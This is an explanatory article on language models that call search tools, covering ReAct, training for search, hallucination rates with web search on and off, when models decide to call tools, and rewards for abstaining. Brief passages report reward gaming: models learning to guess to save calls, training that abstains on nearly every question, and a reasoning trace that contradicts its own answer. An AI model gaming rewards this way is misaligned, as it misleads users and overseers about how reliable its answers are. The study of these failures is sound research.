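In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, Yao and colleagues also say that ReAct improves "human interpretability and trustworthiness". They argue that readers can tell which information came from Wikipedia and which from the model, and can see the basis for each action in the model's thoughts. The *San Marco* attempt supports the first claim, since readers can see that the search failed and the model supplied the 2013 film itself.

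There is less evidence about the thoughts. In a text game set in a household, a person removed a hallucinated sentence from one of the model's thoughts and added hints to another, and the model then completed a task it had failed. This suggests that thoughts can affect later actions, but it doesn't show that they are faithful. A trace can even contradict its answer, as in one chain-of-thought attempt where the model concluded that Vanderbilt University was founded before Emory University, then gave the correct answer, Emory.

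### Training smaller models to search

When prompting the smaller 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods, apparently because a few examples weren't enough to teach both reasoning and searching. Yao and colleagues then had PaLM-540B produce ReAct attempts, kept 3,000 that reached the correct answer, and trained the smaller models on them. They did the same for the other methods.

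After this training, ReAct was the best of the four methods. With ReAct, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method on PaLM-540B. Yao and colleagues explain that training on answers from memory teaches a model particular facts, some of them possibly hallucinated, while training on searches teaches it how to find facts. This fits the training results, in which models trained to answer from memory soon got worse, while those trained to search kept improving with more training steps. However, the selection of training examples checked only the final answer. If 6% of correct attempts contained a hallucination, as in the labelled sample, around 180 of the 3,000 training examples did too.

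Later experiments found much the same pattern. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with ReAct, replaced the Wikipedia actions with a Google search and tested 500 HotpotQA questions. When only prompted, GPT-4 scored 45.0% with chain of thought and 42.0% with ReAct, while GPT-3.5 scored 28.0% with chain of thought and 31.4% with ReAct. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions and measured 34% for chain of thought and 32% for ReAct. These gaps are too small, on so few questions, to show which method is better. Zhou and colleagues reached 71% by exploring many sequences of thoughts and actions, but their software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, which an ordinary user couldn't provide.

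Training again made a clearer difference. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 500 successful ReAct attempts written by GPT-4, which raised its score from 31.4% to 39.2%. The same training raised the small open model Llama-2-7B from 14.8% to 26.2%. Adding training examples answered from memory brought GPT-3.5 to 41.0%. Picking the best method for each question after the fact would have given 52.0%, though part of that gain comes from having several chances to be right.

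In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of example attempts. The model tries many times, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, in this case an exact match with the reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, reached 43.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 24.2% after the same kind of training without search. It also did better with search on the six other question sets they tried. So alternating reasoning and search can raise accuracy, at least when a model has trained for it. The search tool was also better than ReAct's, matching passages by meaning instead of by page title, and answering "I don't know" earned no more reward than a wrong answer.

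### What later systems kept

Later work still uses the loop of thought, action and result. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes it as a canonical control loop for tool use by prompting. The research agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) follows the same pattern, but it can search the web, open pages, search Wikipedia and run code.

Models trained to reason no longer need hand-written examples to produce thoughts between actions. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes how they write reasoning at every step and can then make several tool calls at once, whereas ReAct made one at a time. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* also describes Claude reasoning about each tool result before acting.

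Later evidence also supports ReAct's idea that a thought matters because it stays in the context. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports an experiment that compared keeping the model's earlier thoughts with removing them before each new step. Keeping them gave consistently better scores, with the largest gains in long searches and software engineering.

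## Web search switched on and off

ReAct could read only Wikipedia pages, but today's commercial models search the open web. A few teams have tested the same model with search on and off, and search lowered the error rate in most of these comparisons. The errors that remained ranged from under 1% of claims to more than a third, depending on the test.

### Two models on HalluHard

The high figures come from HalluHard, the benchmark of three-turn conversations with citations that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026. They ran two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, with and without web search. The open-weight models they tested had no built-in search. The rates below are shares of checked claims, except for coding, where they are shares of responses.

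| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. For Opus, adding search made a bigger difference than moving from a small model to a large one. Without search, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the same family, averaged 79.5%. Opus without search was 19.5 points lower, and adding search lowered its rate by another 29.8 points.

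With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking did 2.1 points worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did 3.3 points worse on coding. Both differences could be due to chance, so neither is good evidence that search does harm. The legal rates are based on at most 1,500 claims each, so a difference between two such rates would have to exceed about 3.4 points to be distinguishable from chance, even if the claims were independent. For coding, with 600 responses per condition, the threshold is about 5 points. The lack of a clear benefit in these two cases still needs explaining, because search helped so much elsewhere.

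Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. On legal cases, reasoning alone lowered its rate from 46.4% to 33.5%, and adding search lowered it no further. On medical guidelines, reasoning made no real difference (72.7% without it and 74.0% with it), but search lowered the rate by 25 percentage points.

The reason may lie in the questions. One legal question asks whether a witness at a mechanic's trial for assaulting a nurse can testify that the mechanic had spoken the night before of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The answer depends on a standard rule of evidence about statements of intent. That rule probably appears many times in a strong model's training data, so the hard part is applying it. One medical question asks for authoritative guidelines on protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, with examples of their targets. Answering it requires details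 from particular documents, which a search can supply but further thought mostly can't.

This can't be the whole explanation, because search lowered Opus 4.5's error rate on the legal questions by 11.8 points, while more reasoning effort hardly changed it. Effort mattered much more for GPT-5.2. At its highest effort setting and without search, its error rate on legal cases was 25.7%, compared with 35.6% with search at the default setting. For legal questions, raising that model's reasoning effort might therefore have been more useful than turning on search.

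Search roughly halved the rate of coding errors for GPT-5.2-thinking but didn't help Opus 4.5. Typical errors were an instruction to install a package called pandas-pro, which doesn't exist, or a call to a real function with an argument it doesn't accept. The second kind was more common. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because function names appear all over the web, while the details of how a function behaves often appear only in its full documentation or source code. Search could evidently find the information needed, since it helped GPT-5.2-thinking, so it is unclear why Opus didn't improve. Fan and colleagues left search at each company's default settings, which can let a model decide whether to search, and Opus may have searched less when writing code.

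For the same reason, all the figures in the table measure the gain from turning the option on. Forcing the model to search might have produced larger gains.

HalluHard may also understate the value of search. Fan and colleagues wanted questions about material that the models had seen in training, so they chose research papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines available before 2023. Hardly any of the questions resemble the one about the postponed tram line, which a model could answer correctly only by searching.

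On the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversations, apparently because the model builds on its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. A search that prevents a bad reference in the first turn could therefore also prevent some of the repeats, and the averages in the table would include that benefit. In coding, the rates fell with each turn because the conversations usually narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

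Fan and colleagues have since updated the question set, so newer scores on the benchmark's leaderboard aren't directly comparable with these.

### Real sources that don't back the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report faulty references separately from content that the source doesn't support. With search, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

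These rates overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't back anything. To separate them, let H be the overall hallucination rate and R the share of claims with a faulty reference. Then

$$\text{share citing a real source that doesn't back the claim} = H - R$$

Applied to the research questions, this gives:

| Share of research claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
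|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real source that backs the claim | 16% | 70% | 25% | 47% |
| Real source that doesn't back the claim | 45% | 23% | 47% | 46% |
| Faulty reference | 39% | 7% | 28% | 6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's faulty references and nearly doubled its share of supported claims. But the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them (the middle row) barely changed, and was still almost half. Search reduced both problems for Opus 4.5. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that the source didn't support fell from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5, but only from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

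The errors that remain with web search on are also harder for a reader to catch. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for it, but they have to read the paper to find out that it doesn't make the claim.

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to PDFs. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links that their searches returned. A model may then have only an abstract or a snippet, and it can easily fill in the rest from memory. The judge could download and read the PDF, so it could catch errors in details that the model had no way to check.

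Claude also cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in content failures. If so, part of Opus 4.5's lead comes from citing pages it could read. That is sensible, but a researcher who needs the original papers might still prefer GPT-5.2's references, provided they check each one.

In a *Nature* article that Human Progress excerpted as *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, the AI researcher Akari Asai describes a test of literature reviews in which GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access. That was half the rate of the older GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues measured a similar rate, 38.6%, for Opus 4.5 without search, though the two tests used different questions.

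Measuring how many false claims web search removed requires checking each claim against all available evidence, regardless of which source the model cites.

### OpenAI's figures with browsing on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with web browsing on and off for the *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. It had reason to test both settings because ChatGPT browses the web by default, but many requests from programmers who build on OpenAI's models don't use browsing. The questions came from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 graded the answers. It listed the factual claims in each answer and, in batches of ten, used its own browsing tool to mark each claim true, false or unsure.

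Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims in error:

| Share of claims in error | GPT-5-thinking, browsing off | GPT-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
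| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing lowered the error rate in every row. It removed about three quarters of the errors on biographies for both models, and between a quarter and about two fifths on LongFact. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about arbitrary facts, since a biography is full of dates, places and job titles.

The number of errors that browsing prevents depends on the model's error rate without it. Per 1,000 claims, browsing would prevent about 185 errors for o3 on biographies and four for GPT-5-thinking on concepts.

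The choice of model mattered more than browsing. GPT-5-thinking made fewer errors per claim without browsing than o3 made with it, on all three sets of questions. Without browsing, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's questions about objects, compared with 5.1% for o3 with browsing. GPT-4o may have attempted fewer claims. Comparing these two results could make browsing appear to cause errors.

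Because the grader searched the same web as the model, it may have missed some errors that the model copied from popular pages. Such errors would have to be fairly common to explain a drop from 24.2% to 5.7%, but they could explain much of a drop from 1.1% to 0.7%.

The gain is larger on short questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking, without the web, answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% wrongly. Fan and colleagues cite a figure of 95.1% correct with web search, which means at most 5% of its answers were wrong. SimpleQA suits search unusually well because one good page usually answers a question. A search could also turn up the published answer key.

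OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates on questions like those people ask ChatGPT. With browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims contained an error, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5-thinking's error rate per claim was more than four times its rate on LongFact and FActScore with browsing, which was at most 1%, although the grading differed somewhat. For the everyday questions, OpenAI compared its grader with human checkers, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to be right about errors the checkers had missed, which suggests that human checkers also miss some errors.

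OpenAI published no figure for the same everyday questions with browsing off, so the 4.5% measures the error that remained with search available, not how much error search removed.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing on had a hallucination rate below 1% on everyday prompts in each of five areas, including law and regulation, finance and tax, and current news. On HalluHard's legal questions, the same model with search had a rate of 35.6%.

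Both numbers can be right. OpenAI's grader checks for factual errors in answers to users' questions, most of which are probably easier than a bar exam. An answer that states the law correctly but cites the wrong case would also pass OpenAI's test and fail HalluHard's. OpenAI's number is more relevant to a user who wants to know the notice period for a tenancy, and HalluHard's to a lawyer who has to file the citations in court.

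Hallucination rates also depend on the unit being counted. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a report by the news site Mashable that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower rate with browsing. OpenAI measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with a major error, so figures as far apart as 10.9% and 1% may be counting different things.

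Many of the newer figures don't isolate the effect of search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, but the test was run with a search tool switched on, so it measures the change of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) doesn't separate answers that used a search from answers that didn't. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and checked whether the new model made any error, and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. OpenAI warns against reading the rates as typical of ordinary use, because earlier models had already made errors in these conversations.

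### Why the FACTS scores can't be subtracted

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, tests many models on one benchmark for memory and another for search. GPT-5 scored 55.8 on the first and 77.7 on the second. Because these are different benchmarks, the gap of about 22 points doesn't isolate the effect of search. Even so, the headline of *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article from Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and programmers, also includes the words "Shows Search Tools Help".

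Search tools probably do help, but these two scores can't show it, because the two benchmarks ask different questions. Let M be a model's score from memory and T its score with the search tool, with the subscript 1 for the memory benchmark's questions and 2 for the search benchmark's. Then

$$T_2 - M_1 = (T_2 - M_2) + (M_2 - M_1)$$

The first bracket is the effect of search on the second set of questions. The second bracket is the difference in how well the model can answer the two sets from memory, which has nothing to do with search. FACTS reports T₂ and M₁ but not M₂, which appears in both brackets.

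M₂, GPT-5's score from memory on the search benchmark's questions, is probably low, because Google DeepMind reportedly chose questions that models couldn't answer without search. If M₂ is 15, search added 62.7 points on those questions, and the simple subtraction understates the gain by nearly two thirds. If M₂ is 60, search added only 17.7 points, and the subtraction overstates the gain.

Even the correct figure for the search benchmark wouldn't apply to the memory benchmark, because search can help more on questions that models get wrong when answering from memory. The gain also depends on the search engine. Hacks/Hackers notes that FACTS uses Brave, so the result may differ from GPT-5's with ChatGPT's built-in search.

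Google DeepMind could remedy this by running each model on the search questions with web search switched off, which would supply M₂, and on the memory questions with it switched on. This would take less work than building a benchmark.

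## Deciding when to call a tool

A test that only switches search on and off can't show whether a model searched on the right questions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with no tool, with a forced call and with free choice, and compared the scores question by question. HalluHard and OpenAI's tests lack the forced-call condition.

### Need, utility and a limited number of calls

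Let $s_{NT}(x)$ be a model's score on question x with no tool and $s_{AT}(x)$ its score when it always has to use the tool, both between 0 and 1. The model *needs* the tool if $s_{NT}(x)$ is below some threshold of acceptable quality. The *utility* of the call is

$$\Delta(x) = s_{AT}(x) - s_{NT}(x)$$

Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on the tool, since a search may turn up nothing useful. Utility can't exceed $1 - s_{NT}(x)$, so searching can't improve a perfect answer but can make it worse.

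If calls took no time or money, the best policy in hindsight would be to call whenever Δ(x) is positive. With only K calls, the best policy in hindsight is to use them on the K questions with the largest positive gains. Suppose the gains on four questions would be 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. Two calls add the most, 1.0, when the model uses them on the first and fourth questions. Using them on the first two adds only 0.7.

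For their main web-search test, Wu and colleagues took 500 names of people, places, products and so on from real ChatGPT conversations and asked each model for a paragraph about each one. The score is the share of claims in the paragraph that GPT-4o, with its own web search, judged correct. An answer with no claims scores 0, so admitting ignorance counts the same as getting everything wrong. The search tool returned titles and snippets from up to five Google results. Here are the average scores for four of the models, with the share of questions on which a search took place in brackets:

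| Model | No tool | Forced search | Free choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose fairly well when to search. It got about three quarters of the benefit of forced search with less than a third of the searches. Mistral never searched and so got no benefit, while Gemma searched almost every time. Search hardly changed the average for GPT-5.5.

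Forced search raised many scores and lowered others, which the averages don't show. Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 and above) bands. Without search, 350 of the 500 answers were in the low or middle band, which they count as needing the tool. Forced search moved 154 of these (44%) up a band and 8 down. It also moved 48 of the 150 high-band answers (32%) to a lower band. The other 290 answers (58% of the total) stayed in the same band.

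An answer's score can change a lot within a band. An answer that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 stays in the middle band, while one that slips from 0.91 to 0.89 counts as a decline. The hindsight policy would search for about 300 of the 500 names, so roughly half of the improvements must have happened within a band.

One of the declines involved the name "Sky Blue". GPT-OSS-120B described the colour from memory and scored 1. The search results were all about football clubs, mainly Coventry City, whose nickname is the Sky Blues. Given these results, the model wrote about the clubs and scored 0.58. Its errors included swapping the old and new names of Coventry's stadium.

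Forced search can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On 314 short factual questions, GPT-5.5 got 65% right with no tool, 57% with forced search and 66% when it could choose whether to search. It got 76% right in at least one of the first two conditions, so forced search must have fixed its answers to 11% of the questions and broken its answers to 19%. On the same questions, forced search doubled GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 38% to 76%. The set-up may be unfair to GPT-5.5, because it limited answers to 512 tokens and the tool supplied only snippets.

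### How much of the hindsight score is luck

The "best in hindsight" column takes the better of two scores for every question, so it also picks up lucky ones. Suppose search made no difference at all, and each score simply varied around the same average with standard deviation σ. If the variation is roughly normal, the better of two scores would beat the average by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

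GPT-5.5's hindsight score is about 0.085 above the average of its scores with and without search. A σ of 0.15 would produce that whole gap. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 85% chance of being correct, σ is about 0.11, which would produce a gap of 0.06. Real claims aren't independent, and some names are much easier than others, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of GPT-5.5's apparent room for improvement could be due to chance.

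The problem should be smaller for the open models because Wu and colleagues ran them at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. GPT-5.5 doesn't offer that setting. Even at temperature 0, adding search results changes the wording of the whole answer, and GPT-4o may then extract different claims. Repeat runs would show how much of the gap comes from luck, but Wu and colleagues don't report any.

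The comparison between forced search and free choice avoids this flaw, as does a direct count of where the model searched. In a repeat of the test with Perplexity's search engine, search would have improved 173 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers. The model searched on 79 of those 173, and on 65 others where searching didn't help.

Models also managed search budgets badly. When told the price of a search and how many more searches their budget allowed, most searched less as the price rose, but they routinely exceeded the limit. When they had to calculate the remaining number themselves, none of the open models stayed within the limit.

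### Checks that models skip

It is often unclear beforehand whether a search will help. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, created tasks in which it clearly would. The model sees a small table with five candidates and must name the only one that qualifies or answer that this isn't established. One value that could change the answer is missing, and the model can make one call to get it. The instructions say that missing means unknown, not false.

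Qwen3-32B named a candidate without checking in 33 of 512 first responses, or 6%. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that a missing value could allow a second candidate to qualify, then ruled that candidate out because it couldn't confirm the value. The failures came from 31 prompts, 29 of which failed in only one of two attempts, so random variation in the model's word choice seems to matter a lot.

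A Gemma 4 model called the tool in all 512 responses. That was the right behaviour because every task required a check, but it doesn't show that the model can tell when a check is necessary.

Bronder then resumed Qwen's 33 failed attempts from the point where it had answered. The model withdrew its answer all 33 times when a tool result showed that the answer wasn't justified, but never when the result had the same format and contained no information, so an extra turn alone wasn't enough to make it reconsider.

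This suggests a simple repair, which Bronder tested on a separate set of 64 tasks:

1. The model gives its final answer.
2. A separate program puts every permitted value into the gap and works out the correct answer for each.
3. If these answers differ and the model has named a candidate anyway, the program makes the call itself.
4. The model reads the result and answers again.

The rule added 21 calls and raised the number of correct answers from 54 to all 64. Of the 21 unsupported answers it caught, it corrected the 10 that were wrong and did not change the 11 that were right by luck. The program needed only the table and the rules of the task, not the hidden value.

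Those requirements also limit the rule, because no program can list every missing fact that might matter to an ordinary question about the world. Bronder didn't measure how often the rule would trigger needless checks in normal use. Qwen skipped the check in a third of these 64 tasks, compared with 6% in the larger experiment, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how often models skip checks elsewhere.

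Commercial models skip searches too. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested them on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training ended, such as who currently holds some office. The models could search up to twice but weren't told to. GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, GPT-5 on 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.9%. They got every question wrong when they didn't search.

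Skipped searches explain only a minority of the errors. GPT-5 answered 28.6% of questions incorrectly, and skipped searches account for 7.9 points of that, or about 28% of its errors. For the other three models, the share ranged from about 18% to 40%. Most of the remaining errors came after a search, typically because the query was poor or the source was outdated.

### Calls that models don't need

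Models also make many unnecessary calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built When2Tool, a benchmark with tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one may ask about an invented entity that no model can have encountered in training. On 750 easy tasks, the small model Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

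The obvious fix is to tell the model to hold back. Sun and colleagues tried this with six open models. Asking them to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Calling tools expensive and asking for sparing use did reduce calls, but in the wrong places:

| Change per 100 tasks | Calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −55 | −6 |
| Medium | −47 | −8 |
| Hard | −35 | −11 |

The models saved about nine calls for each correct answer they lost on easy tasks, but only three on hard ones. Combining the same instruction with reasoning about whether a tool was needed increased the loss on hard tasks to 29 correct answers per 100, partly because the Llama models often described the call they were going to make but never made a valid one.

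Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, report that tools lowered accuracy on school maths problems that models could already solve. Gemini 3's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. However, they counted a problem as solvable if a model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without tools, and then used the same attempts as the baseline. This selects for lucky attempts, so part of the drop would probably appear even if the models tried again without tools. A cleaner finding is that the strongest models still called a tool about 20% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant to the question.

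With web search, unnecessary calls may be a price worth paying. Kale also asked 783 questions about facts from before the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5-mini searched on 607 of them, although without search it had answered 244 of those correctly. Searching broke 26 of these answers, but it fixed 246 of the other 363. At about a cent per search, few users would want the model to search much less. (The equivalent breakdowns for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are hard to use, because they don't fit the overall accuracy that Kale reports for those models.)

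Kale also found that accuracy was highest on questions where a model didn't search and lowest where it searched twice, and took this as a sign that unnecessary searching does harm. The pattern could just as well arise because models search more on harder questions.

### Searching when the model is unsure

If a model needs to search when it doesn't know the answer, its own uncertainty is a natural trigger. The memory-first rule in the ReAct experiment worked this way, starting a search when the model's sampled answers disagreed. Wu and colleagues trace the idea through later work by Jiang and colleagues in 2023 and Su and colleagues in 2024, who used uncertainty to decide when to retrieve. In a simple version, the software monitors the probability of each token, and if one falls below a threshold, it pauses the model, runs a search and lets the model continue with the results. In 2024, Jeong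 and colleagues introduced Adaptive-RAG, in which a small separate model reads the question and chooses between no retrieval, one round and several rounds.

Wu and colleagues retrained the Adaptive-RAG classifier to decide whether GPT-OSS-120B should search. It selected 348 of the 500 names for searching, and the score was 0.71. Choosing 348 names at random should give about the same score, because 70% of the searches should bring 70% of the 0.15 gain from searching for every name. The wording of a question apparently reveals little about what a particular model knows.

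Asking the model how confident it is works better, but has limits. In Kale's test, stated confidence typically differed from actual accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points without web search and by 17 to 27 points with it, as the models became overconfident. A system that uses stated confidence to decide when to call a tool should therefore ask for it before offering the tool. Like the memory-first rule, such a system will still miss outdated facts that the model is sure of.

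### Reading need from hidden states

A model may carry information about whether it can answer that its words don't express. As it reads a question, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*, from which it goes on to predict the next token. Sun and colleagues used these states as follows:

1. They made each model answer 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed.
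2. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of each task, before the model had written anything.
3. They fitted a simple linear classifier to predict the label from these numbers.
4. On new tasks, the software started the model's reply with a sentence that matched the prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model then continued from there.

Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. Starting replies this way cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, compared with 11.1 points when models were told to use tools sparingly.

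Real questions are harder to sort. Wu and colleagues trained similar estimators for six open models. The estimators ranked pairs correctly 55% to 80% of the time on the names from ChatGPT conversations, and 54% to 67% of the time on real user queries. Guessing would give 50%. When2Tool may be easier because its hard tasks contain huge numbers or unfamiliar names, which make them look different from its easy ones.

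Even a mediocre estimator can be useful. For GPT-OSS-120B, it triggered searches for about 70% of the names and the score was 0.76 to 0.78, depending on the run, at least matching forced search. With a search budget of 20% or 40%, it improved most of the other models' scores by one to four points. However, the baseline for that comparison is weak because it runs the first searches the model requests until the budget runs out. For a model like Gemma, which calls search almost every time, that is close to choosing at random.

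Wu and colleagues had much less success predicting utility, because that depends on what the search will return. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which people using GPT-5.5 or Claude through their makers' services don't have.

### Training models to search, and to give up

Reinforcement learning can train a model to decide when to call a tool. For Search-R1, Jin and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. They excluded the retrieved text when updating the weights, because the model hadn't written it and shouldn't learn to produce it. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, also trained models to search without any worked examples of the reasoning.

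Both used a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each question several times and each attempt i gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, five are wrong and one says "I don't know". The two right attempts score +1.73 and all the others −0.58. Training thus discourages the honest abstention exactly as much as the false answers.

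Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B before and after ReSearch training, telling both versions to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. Training raised accuracy from 41.25% to 51.25% and cut abstentions from 18.75% to 3.65%. On the 80 test questions, that means about eight more right answers, twelve fewer abstentions and four more wrong answers. The rise in wrong answers could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training reduced them.

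Rewarding abstention, the apparent remedy, can easily make a model abstain too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for abstaining. A model trained this way from scratch ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions. The formula above suggests why such a small reward had this effect. If seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention scores +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. On hard questions, early training therefore reinforces abstention as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer.

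Liu and colleagues give the model a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, but only if none of its attempts at that question is right. This rule alone still held back accuracy, so they turn the abstention reward off early in training, unless abstentions fall below 5%, and apply it fully once accuracy stops improving. Even then, they withhold it on questions where the model's attempts still produce many different answers, so that the model keeps exploring. They report that answers were more reliable than with the correctness reward alone and that average accuracy did not fall.

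Zhang and colleagues instead vary the payment with the question. They first estimate the probability p that the model answers it correctly, and then pay

$$R = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

for abstaining, with an adjustment if the model abstains more or less often than expected. The value γ = 0.2 worked best. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time then pays only 0.02 for abstaining, while one that it gets right 5% of the time pays 0.45. Before the adjustment, abstaining is the better bet when p is below about 25%.

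They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples of searching. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the accuracy and abstention figures they report:

| Payment for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Varied by question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Compared with no such reward, the varied reward leads to 23 fewer right answers and 157 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right answer does good. The fixed reward prevents about as many wrong answers but loses nearly three times as many right ones. Both tests used small models searching Wikipedia, so they don't show how well the same rewards would work for much larger systems that search the open web.

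Rewards can also discourage unnecessary calls. Zeng and colleagues found that training on correctness alone made models call tools more and more often, by up to 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls on maths problems fell by 61–67% with no loss of accuracy. However, a model may learn to save calls by guessing. *SAAS* (2026) describes a reward that guards against this by deducting points for searches only when the final answer is fully correct. It deducts points for every search if the model could have answered from memory, only for searches beyond the minimum if the model needed to search, and for none if the need is unclear.

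## When tool results mislead or fail to arrive

A model that decides to search still depends on the results it gets. A search may return pages about a slightly different subject, and a database may return a blank where a number should be. Models mostly cope with explicit error messages, but they do much worse when a wrong or empty result looks like a normal one.

### Right topic, wrong page

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions in six languages about same-day BBC News stories over 14 days in February 2026. All six could search the web. Search helped, since turning it off lowered accuracy on the questions about the US and Canada from 89–97% to 51–61%. Even so, the chatbots made 1,497 errors in 12,600 answers.

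In 38.8% of these errors (4.6% of all answers), the chatbot didn't find relevant content. In another 32.7% (3.9% of all answers), it found a page on the right topic that gave different details. It misread the right page in only 3.3% (0.4% of all answers).

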